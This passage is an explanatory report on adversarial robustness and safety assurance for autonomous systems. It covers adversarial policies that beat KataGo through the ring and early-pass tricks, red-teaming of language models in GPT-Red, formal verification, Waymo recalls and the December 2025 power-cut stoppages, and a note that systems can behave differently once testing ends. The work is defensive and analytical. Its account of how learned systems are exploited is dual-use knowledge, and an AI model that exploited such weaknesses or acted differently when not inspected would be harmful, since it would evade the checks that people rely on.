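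In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker, with less than 3% as much training as the runner, won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the sight of the blocker caused the falls. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so random behaviour would rarely have exposed the weakness.

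Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new blocker, which tripped the runner and won at least as often as the first. The walking robot that Shi and colleagues retrained did better, since their new adversaries failed to topple it.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoid robots were not very good at their tasks, so a more capable system might have been harder to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a data-centre chip. It looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, measured in visits per move. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best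 human players.

A match in July 2026 illustrates that strength. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. Few observers had expected him to win, because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten professionals who had the same head start.

Wang and colleagues could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but could not see the network's weights. Their adversary started with random weights and learned from games against KataGo. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so the researchers first trained it against early versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

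The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

They trained another adversary against the patched version. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Extra search helped, but not enough to be a practical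 defence.

Human amateurs can beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats them. The adversary is good at creating one kind of position that KataGo misjudges and poor at almost everything else. KataGo had mostly practised against opponents that played like itself, which did little to teach it about such positions. In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training had not reached such a strategy.

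Ordinary use had not revealed the weaknesses either. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from records of the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

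### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the retrained KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary with 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other used a different type of neural network. KataGo has a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain the trouble with large rings. The new program was trained with a vision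 transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often adversaries won.

| Defence | Original adversary | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Low single digits | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits (a different adversary) |
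| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

A developer who tested only against the original adversary would have judged all three defences successful. In the last row, the program lost far more often to the new adversary even though it had 128 times as much search.

Most of the new adversaries still used rings, with small differences in the ring's shape or the stones inside it. People find all these variants about equally easy to handle, but the retrained programs did not generalize well from one to another. Incomplete search is therefore only part of the problem, since the developers had found the ring attack and trained against many examples of it, and much of the weakness remained. One new adversary also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, after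 6% as much training as KataGo.

The defences made attacks harder in some conditions. After the program had been retrained nine times, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and training the adversary further did not help. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

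Research on machine-learning security has repeatedly found that defences tested only on fixed attacks fail once someone designs an attack specifically for them. *AutoDojo* (2026) points out the reason, which is that the attacker always moves last.

### Newer programs and other games

A newer network design mixes convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports that it plays better than a purely convolutional network and reduces the ring attack's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%, measured on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The earlier defences also did well against the original adversary, so we can infer little from this result about how the new design would perform against an adversary trained to beat it.

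Newly trained adversaries have also exposed weaknesses in other games, though not equally in all of them. *GARIP* (2026) froze programs trained by ordinary self-play and trained a new opponent against each. The new opponent won 79% of games in Connect Four but only 25% in another board game, where self-play had steadily improved the program's resistance. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exploitability scores of 0.96 and 0.91 for one frozen program on the two sides of the screen; lower scores are better. Human players could also beat the tested programs fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. Go is therefore not unique, but win rates from Go can't be used to predict results for other systems.

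Evidence from language models is more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model and several defending models together, so that each side keeps facing a better opponent. This improved the defenders' results on attacks held out from training. Using several defenders also helped, because the attacker had to look for each one's weaknesses instead of relying on a single strong attack. Held-out attacks are a harder test than familiar ones, but an attack trained against the finished defender would be harder still.

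### When every attempt has a cost

An adversary in Go can lose millions of games and use up only computing time. Someone who attacks the shuttle has to travel to the route, may need equipment, and risks injury or arrest. Even the humanoid contests, which needed far less training than Go, took 20 million time steps. At two steps a second, that would mean interfering with a real shuttle for 116 days without a break. The attacker also has less freedom to place cars and pedestrians than a Go player has to place stones, which can go on almost any empty point.

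Suppose each attempt on the shuttle succeeds with probability q, and after each failed attempt the attacker is caught with probability c. If the attacker continues until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

q / (q + (1 − q)c).

If q is 1 in 1,000 and nobody ever catches the attacker, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If c is 2%, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 4.8%. A weakness that would be decisive in Go may therefore be a modest risk on the road, and guards, cameras and police can reduce that risk without changes to the driving software.

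This protection is much weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere. If practice raises q from 0.1% to 20% while c stays at 2%, the chance of success rises to 93%. An attacker might rent the same model of vehicle or run a copy of its software in a simulator. Wang and colleagues' attack relied on this kind of access to KataGo, whose network they could query as often as they liked.

Practising on a different system is less effective. Without further training, the adversary that had learned to beat KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. But even a 3.5% chance of winning each game gives a 51% chance of at least one win in twenty independent attempts. An attack developed in a simulator also has to work despite the reality gap, the differences between the simulator and the real world.

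If attackers share what they learn, the maker has to count all their attempts together, including those on other vehicles with the same software. After the ring attack became public, other players used it against several of the strongest Go programs without having to search for it themselves, much as the man in Denver copied the traffic-cone trick.

A Go program is easier to defend than a road vehicle in one respect. Go is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and a perfect player would have no weakness to exploit. Gleave and colleagues avoided studying driving because it is partly cooperative, and even the best possible driver may be exploitable. The shuttle can be exploited because it stops for people, and a better search can't remove that weakness.

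The maker would need a proof that covers every allowed attack if the attacker had unlimited attempts, but if attempts are limited, it can instead try to show that finding a successful attack takes more attempts than a plausible attacker would make. To do this, it could freeze the finished software, train new adversaries against it, and record how often they succeed as they get more attempts. It should count practice on copies separately from attempts on the real shuttle, because the attacker risks being caught only on the real shuttle.

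The result would be an estimate of how much effort an attack takes with the methods the maker tried, and a better method could take much less. For example, after nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost to a new adversary at 256 visits that had needed less training than the original adversary had needed against the undefended program. Wang and colleagues still think that much more training of this kind could plausibly make exploiting KataGo take too much effort to be practical.

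## What can be proved about all attacks of a given kind?

If attackers can keep trying until something works, the maker needs a guarantee that does not depend on probabilities. Let A be the set of attacks that the guarantee covers, for example every way of changing each pixel of a camera image by at most 1%. The guarantee then has the form

for every x in A, f(x) satisfies ψ,

where f is the simulation or model and ψ is the safety property, as before. An attack that would arise by chance once in a billion trips counts as much as a common one. A distributionally robust bound still tolerates some failures, whereas this statement tolerates none. A single failed test disproves it, but A usually contains far too many attacks to test one by one, so a proof has to deal with whole sets of inputs at once.

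### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the set of states a system could be in at each moment, given limits on the disturbances. The system is safe if none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains.

Suppose the shuttle knows its position to within 0.2 metres and is driving at 6.9 metres per second, give or take 0.1. Wind and slopes can change its speed by up to 0.5 metres per second every second. After one second it has travelled about 6.9 metres, with an error of at most

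0.2 + 0.1 × 1 + ½ × 0.5 × 1² = 0.55 metres.

It is therefore somewhere between 6.35 and 7.45 metres along the road, and it cannot have hit a car parked 8 metres away. After two seconds the error can be 1.4 metres. The exact sets are usually too hard to compute for realistic systems, so programs compute slightly larger sets that contain them. The calculation can fail to prove that a safe system is safe, but if the model is right, it never shows an unsafe one to be safe.

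*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) applies the method to a car that follows a planned path despite disturbances and measurement errors. The unsafe region is the space beyond the road's edge or occupied by other vehicles. To make the calculation manageable, the paper replaces the realistic vehicle model with a single moving point that obeys linear equations. The proof covers the steering and braking controller, but not the cameras or neural networks needed to detect other vehicles.

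### Neural-network verification

Verifying a network means proving that its output has some property for every input in a given range. The method that needs the least compute passes intervals through the network layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. The interval method does not track that both results depend on the same inputs, so it gives a range of −4 to 4. If the safe limit is 3, the method cannot prove that the output is safe, even though it is.

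Better methods keep a formula linking each layer to the original inputs. If that is still too imprecise, the program splits the problem into cases. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the program can handle negative and positive inputs to one unit separately, then split again on another unit. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Programs can usually rule out most of them in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast for every network.

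The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for drones. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, to choose turn advisories. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for a much larger network, an image classifier with 19 convolutional layers and, by the competition's figures, at most 3.8 million adjustable parameters. The competition's benchmarks also include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of its 18 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel.

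Networks that process complex scenes are harder to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks uses two vision transformers, which its designers shrank to under 80,000 parameters each to make verification feasible. The transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The property covers only attacks that change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it is outside A.

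Even a complete proof about ACAS Xu would not protect it against a false aircraft, because none of the network's five inputs indicates whether the aircraft is real.

A smaller problem is that many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes attempts to verify the code that runs. The tools solved fewer than 10% of the tasks involving whole networks, and networks of 64 to 512 units were at the limit of their abilities. Verification programs can also have bugs, which is why the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

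### Patches of any appearance

A patch defence can give a guarantee without analysing the network's internal workings. PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, covers part of an image with a blank square, runs a classifier on the result, and repeats this with the square in other positions. The positions are close enough together that, wherever a patch up to a certain size is placed, at least one square hides it. The method also runs the classifier with two squares covering the image at once. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of squares, no patch up to that size can change the method's final label, whatever the patch looks like.

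PatchCleanser relies on labels matching exactly, but a robot's movements are continuous, and two good movements may differ slightly. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, CertVLA hides one square of the image and computes an action. It then also hides each possible second square in turn and checks that the action hardly changes. One of the second squares must cover the patch, so an action that passes every check is close to one the model would have produced with the patch erased. If the action fails a check, CertVLA starts again with another first square. If no first square works, the robot uses an uncertified action. A run is certified only if every action in it is certified.

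In simulation, one model completed 94% of its tasks under patch attack, all of them with a certificate. Another completed 83.5%, but only 61.75% with a certificate. A real robot arm, tested ten times in each condition, succeeded nine times without an attack, four times with a patch and no defence, and six times with a patch and CertVLA, including three certified runs. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be chance.

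The certificate guarantees only that the action is consistent. If hiding part of the image makes the model choose the same wrong action every time, that action is still consistent. To conclude that the task will succeed, one must also assume that any run with such consistent actions completes it. Lu and colleagues support this assumption with tests, not a proof.

CertVLA only needs to run the model, so it works with very large models, including one with 7 billion parameters. However, it can need a lot of computing time. With 64 squares, one of the settings tested, a single decision could take up to 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,160 runs of the model, although the program stops checking a square as soon as that square fails. The calibration in the main results also allows the check to reject up to half of all runs in which nobody attacks.

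The defence covers a patch whatever its content, including the handwritten board that tells the shuttle to turn back, even if nobody thought of its wording. But the board has to be small enough in the image. Suppose the certificate covers patches up to 38 pixels wide, and the board spans 25 pixels at a distance of 20 metres. It looks larger as the shuttle approaches, and at about 13 metres it exceeds that limit. The certificate doesn't cover two boards on opposite sides of the road at any distance, since A contains only single patches.

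### Rules that limit what other drivers do

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, puts limits on behaviour instead of images. Its best-known rule sets a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the shuttle's speed and w is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The shuttle takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The vehicle ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms add up to the longest distance the shuttle can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the vehicle ahead can stop. If d is negative, no gap is necessary.

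If both vehicles drive at 25 kilometres an hour, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 1, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 7.5 metres. If the shuttle keeps this distance and brakes on time, it cannot hit the vehicle ahead, no matter when that vehicle's driver brakes. RSS has similar rules for sideways movement and right of way. A separate program can check planned movements against the rules, so the proof does not depend on the size of the driving software.

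The model assumes that the shuttle correctly perceives the other vehicles and that they stay within the limits. A hostile driver can exceed B by steering into a parked truck and stopping almost instantly. The last term then disappears, the shuttle needs 10.5 metres instead of 7.5, and it can hit the wreck at up to about 18 kilometres an hour. RSS also assigns fault to a driver who cuts in too closely, but that does not protect the shuttle's passengers from injury. Two drivers can also slowly box in the shuttle without breaking a distance rule.

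### Carrying a proof from the simulator to the road

All these proofs are about models. To apply one to a real vehicle, the maker has to limit how much the two can differ. Let m(x) be the clearance, the smallest distance between the shuttle and any obstacle under condition x. If

|m_real(x) − m_sim(x)| ≤ e and m_sim(x) > e for every x in A,

then m_real(x) is at least m_sim(x) − e, which is above zero, so the real shuttle doesn't hit anything. With a simulated clearance of 2.0 metres and an e of 0.5 metres, the real clearance is at least 1.5 metres.

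Suppose an attacker shifts the shuttle's estimate of its position by 3 metres, so that it passes 3 metres closer to a parked car than the estimate indicates. The simulator, which does not include the attack, still gives a clearance of 2.0 metres, but the real shuttle hits the car. The arithmetic is still correct, but the assumption that e is at most 0.5 metres is false. The maker could raise the limit on e to 3.5 metres to cover this attack, but then the simulated clearance would have to exceed 3.5 metres everywhere, which few streets allow. Researchers have achieved larger shifts on real vehicles.

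*D-World* (2026) applies the rule to robots whose exact physical properties are unknown. The simulator runs a planned movement with every combination of the lowest and highest plausible values for properties such as friction and mass. If the margin exceeds e in every combination, the movement also works on the real robot, provided that e bounds the remaining difference and that the values giving a large enough margin form a convex set, meaning one without gaps or dents. The simulator does not guarantee convexity, since a robot might cope with both low and high friction but slip in between.

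### Measuring e on real machines

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, estimated e from hardware trials. They gave random commands to wheeled robots at random positions in the Robotarium, a shared test facility, and compared each result with a simple model's prediction one time step ahead. The largest difference in 600 trials was 0.198, on a scale that combines position and heading. The rule of three then gives 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of such differences are no larger. For a four-legged robot, 100 trials gave the same confidence that at least 97% of differences are no larger than the largest observed in those trials.

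They then added random errors of up to this size to the model and used it to choose controllers. The controllers succeeded in all 40 further tests on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one, without any adjustment on the hardware.

This is a useful way to build a controller, but it does not give an e that holds in every allowed condition. Up to 0.5% of time steps can exceed the limit. If the steps are independent, as many as 63% of 200-step runs could exceed it at least once. The percentages also apply only to positions and commands drawn the same way as in the trials, so the guarantee is again about a distribution. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly warns that engineers must recheck corrections based on paired real and simulated trials whenever the controller or the conditions change.

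Letting e vary with the situation avoids using the worst value everywhere, but it adds assumptions. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) reran a controller that relied on an earlier gap estimate of this kind, which assumed that the simulator always responds identically to the same command. In a simulator with random noise, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The paper's own method allows for the noise, but it measures the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, so it does not cover the gap between the simulator and real hardware.

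Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that more trials cannot remove the need for assumptions. Their theorem concerns a planned series of commands that takes a machine into a situation unlike any in the trials. The real machine could behave there in many ways that all fit the existing data. A certifier that has to be right about all of them must either refuse to certify the plan or give a range of outcomes too wide to be useful.

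The solution is to assume a limit on how fast the error can change. For example, suppose that trials at 20 kilometres an hour show an error of 0.1 metres, and that the error changes by at most 0.02 metres for each extra kilometre an hour. The error is then at most 0.2 metres at 25 kilometres an hour and 0.7 metres at 50. Huang and colleagues point out that trials can disprove such a limit but can't establish it for situations nobody has tried. It has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of the machine. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for reachability analysis. A safety proof carries over from the model to the real system only if the model's reachable sets contain everything the real system can do, and a finite number of measurements can't prove that they do.

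Engineers can also check the assumption while the vehicle is driving. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines a proof about a simplified controller with a monitor that checks whether the real controller stays within the limits the proof assumes. If the real controller exceeds those limits, the proof no longer applies, and the vehicle needs a safe fallback.

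### Limiting the damage

The maker can prepare for attacks it has not thought of by limiting how much harm the shuttle can do. The simplest limit is a speed cap in the motor hardware that the driving software cannot override. With a response time t and braking rate b, the stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2b).

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 9.5 metres to stop from 25 kilometres an hour and 31 metres from 50. Hard braking with no delay would cut the distance from 25 kilometres an hour to about 3.5 metres, but could throw standing passengers to the floor. The table shows how fast the shuttle would hit a stationary obstacle if an attack hid the obstacle until the shuttle was close.

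| Distance at which the shuttle detects the obstacle | Impact speed from 25 km/h | Impact speed from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 20 m | Stops in time | 34 km/h |
| 10 m | Stops in time | 47 km/h |
| 5 m | 22 km/h | 50 km/h |

These figures don't depend on whether a laser, a sticker or a software fault hid the obstacle. An attacker who wants to cause a collision at 25 kilometres an hour has to keep the obstacle hidden until the last 9.5 metres.

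A second, independent sensor makes that harder. If a lidar and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times, and their errors are unrelated, both miss it once in a million times. This multiplication doesn't hold for attacks, because an attacker can disturb both sensors at once, but they would need equipment for two different technologies. The shuttle should brake if either sensor detects something, although a false signal to either one is then enough to stop it.

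A backup controller takes over when the main one proposes something dangerous. It can be far simpler because it only has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop, so engineers may be able to verify it even if the main controller is a huge neural network. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a test of a related design, in which a small safety module could override the main controller of a wheeled indoor robot. Verification showed the module to be safe for 77.1% of its possible inputs. The robot's collision rate was 27.8% without the module. With it, the robot had no collisions in 18 runs and completed its task equally often, though 18 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%. The guarantee also requires properly calibrated safety sensors, so it would not hold if a laser blinded them.

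Several attacks still work. Someone can push a person or an object into the road less than 9.5 metres ahead, or ram the shuttle with another vehicle. An attacker who hides an obstacle from every sensor can still cause a collision, though a slower one. Cones, false obstacles and drivers who box the shuttle in become more effective, because these safeguards all respond by stopping the shuttle. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street, but not on a railway crossing or when someone outside wants to hurt the passengers. In those cases the shuttle would need another safe action, such as driving slowly to a guarded stop under a remote operator's control.

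### Is the problem now in the threat model?

One could object that even after proving the shuttle safe against every attack in A, the maker still has to ask whether real attackers will use only those attacks. The theorem by Huang and colleagues makes part of this objection precise by showing that no amount of data can replace an assumption about untested conditions.

But the remaining question can be much easier. A colour patch of 38 by 38 pixels can have more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different appearances, too many for any search to try. With a patch certificate, the maker only has to check whether the patch fits in the square, which can be done for a given board with a tape measure and a camera.

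Assumptions also differ in how easily an attacker can break them. Anyone can bring a larger board, but exceeding the speed cap would require tampering with the shuttle's hardware, which the maker can lock away and inspect. An attacker can break some physical assumptions too. The stopping distance of 9.5 metres assumes that the tyres grip well enough to brake at 4 metres per second squared. If someone pours oil on the road and braking falls to 1 metre per second squared, the shuttle needs nearly 28 metres.

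The objection is therefore a good reason to attack the assumptions as seriously as the software. For each assumption, the maker can look for the easiest way to break it and try that on the real shuttle. If a bucket of oil is enough, the maker should lower the speed cap or narrow the claim before attempting a more elaborate proof.

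## What happens to the guarantee after deployment?

A safety certificate describes one version of a system, tested against the conditions and attacks its maker knew about at the time. After deployment, the maker changes the software, the fleet grows, and strangers learn how the vehicles react. Any of these can make the certificate outdated, even if every test behind it was sound.

### Software updates

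A clean test record applies only to the software version that was tested. A maker that releases new software every few weeks may be tempted to retest only the behaviour it meant to change. A fault in Waymo's robotaxis shows how hard it is to tell what else a change will affect.

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. Some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025. The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. The fault appeared only when the release changed one of the feature's inputs, the predictions of what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes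 classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and needing to move.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, and the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Eight weeks from first known case to completed repair is reasonable for in-service monitoring, but the repair may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The regulator is still investigating the causes, so the later incidents may come from a different fault.

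### Waymo's average record

Despite such faults, Waymo has a very good average record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows Waymo's comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
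| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The company did this analysis itself, but it uses crashes it must report to the regulator and publishes the data for others to check. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, a US insurance industry institute, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common.

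Waymo's total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for demonstrating a low death rate. But their figure assumes no deaths and an unchanging system, and Waymo's miles span many software releases. The figures for human drivers also exclude freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence of how safely Waymo's cars drive on them.

### Failures that happen together

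An average failure rate, such as failures per mile, does not show whether failures are spread out or happen together. Suppose a city has 500 driverless shuttles, and each breaks down on average one day in 10,000. If the breakdowns are independent, one shuttle breaks down about every 20 days. If all 500 share a fault triggered by a rare condition, the city may have no breakdowns for decades and then 500 on the same day. The average is the same in both cases, but 500 shuttles stranded at once could block ambulances across the city.

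Copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software did not recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of which it had updated by 29 June. It had already restricted freeway driving in April, after six similar events in Phoenix.

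In November, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide, although it had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo had no fix other than keeping them off freeways.

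These incidents show that several vehicles can fail at one spot within a short time, and that a fault can return after a repair. The cars were not under attack, and nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, so the incidents add nothing to the injury figures.

### The San Francisco power cut

Vehicles can also fail together because they depend on the same service. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power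 cut also disrupted mobile networks.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there may have been fewer cars than stoppages because one car can stop more than once. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

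The procedure that failed had worked in smaller power cuts. To see why size matters, suppose 50 remote operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour at different times, about 17 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If all 1,000 ask at the same moment, the last car waits ten minutes for its answer. A simulation of one car with an operator always available would never show this delay, however accurately it rendered the dark traffic lights.

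Waymo says it can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so the cars don't need to ask for help at each dark signal. That should help with another power cut, but an attacker might look for a different way to make many cars ask for help at once. The company declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each vehicle, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how large a surge of requests it could handle.

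### What attackers learn from a fleet

Every vehicle on the road gives strangers a chance to watch how the software reacts and try to make it fail. Suppose people make one attempt per vehicle per month, and one attempt in 10,000 finds a trick that works. With ten vehicles, the chance that somebody finds such a trick within a year is about 1.2%. With 1,000 vehicles it is about 70%, and the trick then works on 100 times as many vehicles. A certificate adequate for a ten-vehicle trial may therefore be inadequate for a large fleet, even if the software has not changed.

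One event can quickly become a problem for a whole fleet. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came upon a flooded section of road that it could not cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

Shared software also helps the defender. A maker can send a correction to every vehicle within days, whereas when one human driver learns not to enter flooded roads, other drivers learn nothing. The outcome depends on whether the maker finds and repairs the weakness before others can exploit it. Public recall reports describe faults in some detail, which helps both outside experts and attackers. Waymo had finished the update for the May construction fault before it filed its report on 2 July. In November it had no such update, but it had already taken the cars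 off freeways.

### When inspection ends

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the best-known case of a product that passed its approval tests and then behaved differently in use. The company's diesel cars met legal limits in the laboratory but emitted far more pollution on the road, because their software controlled emissions differently in the two settings. Road measurements exposed the difference, and European regulators later added road tests to the approval rules.

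In that case the maker deceived the regulator, while the shuttle's attacker is an outsider, but both can benefit from knowing when the test is over. Singh proved in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (October 2026) that if inspection ends once a system is certified, the certificate cannot bound the later harm from an adversary who keeps access to the system.

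Road measurements worked well against Volkswagen because its cars polluted every day, so anyone with the right equipment could detect the pollution. An attack that nobody has launched yet leaves nothing to measure. A single road test after approval would therefore be much less effective against an attacker, so the maker has to keep checking for as long as the vehicles are in use.

### Halting a fleet as evidence builds up

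Sequential monitoring does this by updating a score after every trip. Let p₀ be the failure rate that the maker tolerates, and r a higher rate that it wants to detect quickly. The score starts at 1. The maker multiplies it by

r/p₀ after a failure, and by (1 − r)/(1 − p₀) after a clean trip.

The score measures how much better a failure rate of r explains the trips so far than a rate of p₀ does. The maker chooses a small number α and halts the fleet when the score reaches 1/α.

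This rule limits false alarms. If the true failure rate is p₀, the average multiplier is

p₀ × r/p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − r)/(1 − p₀) = r + (1 − r) = 1.

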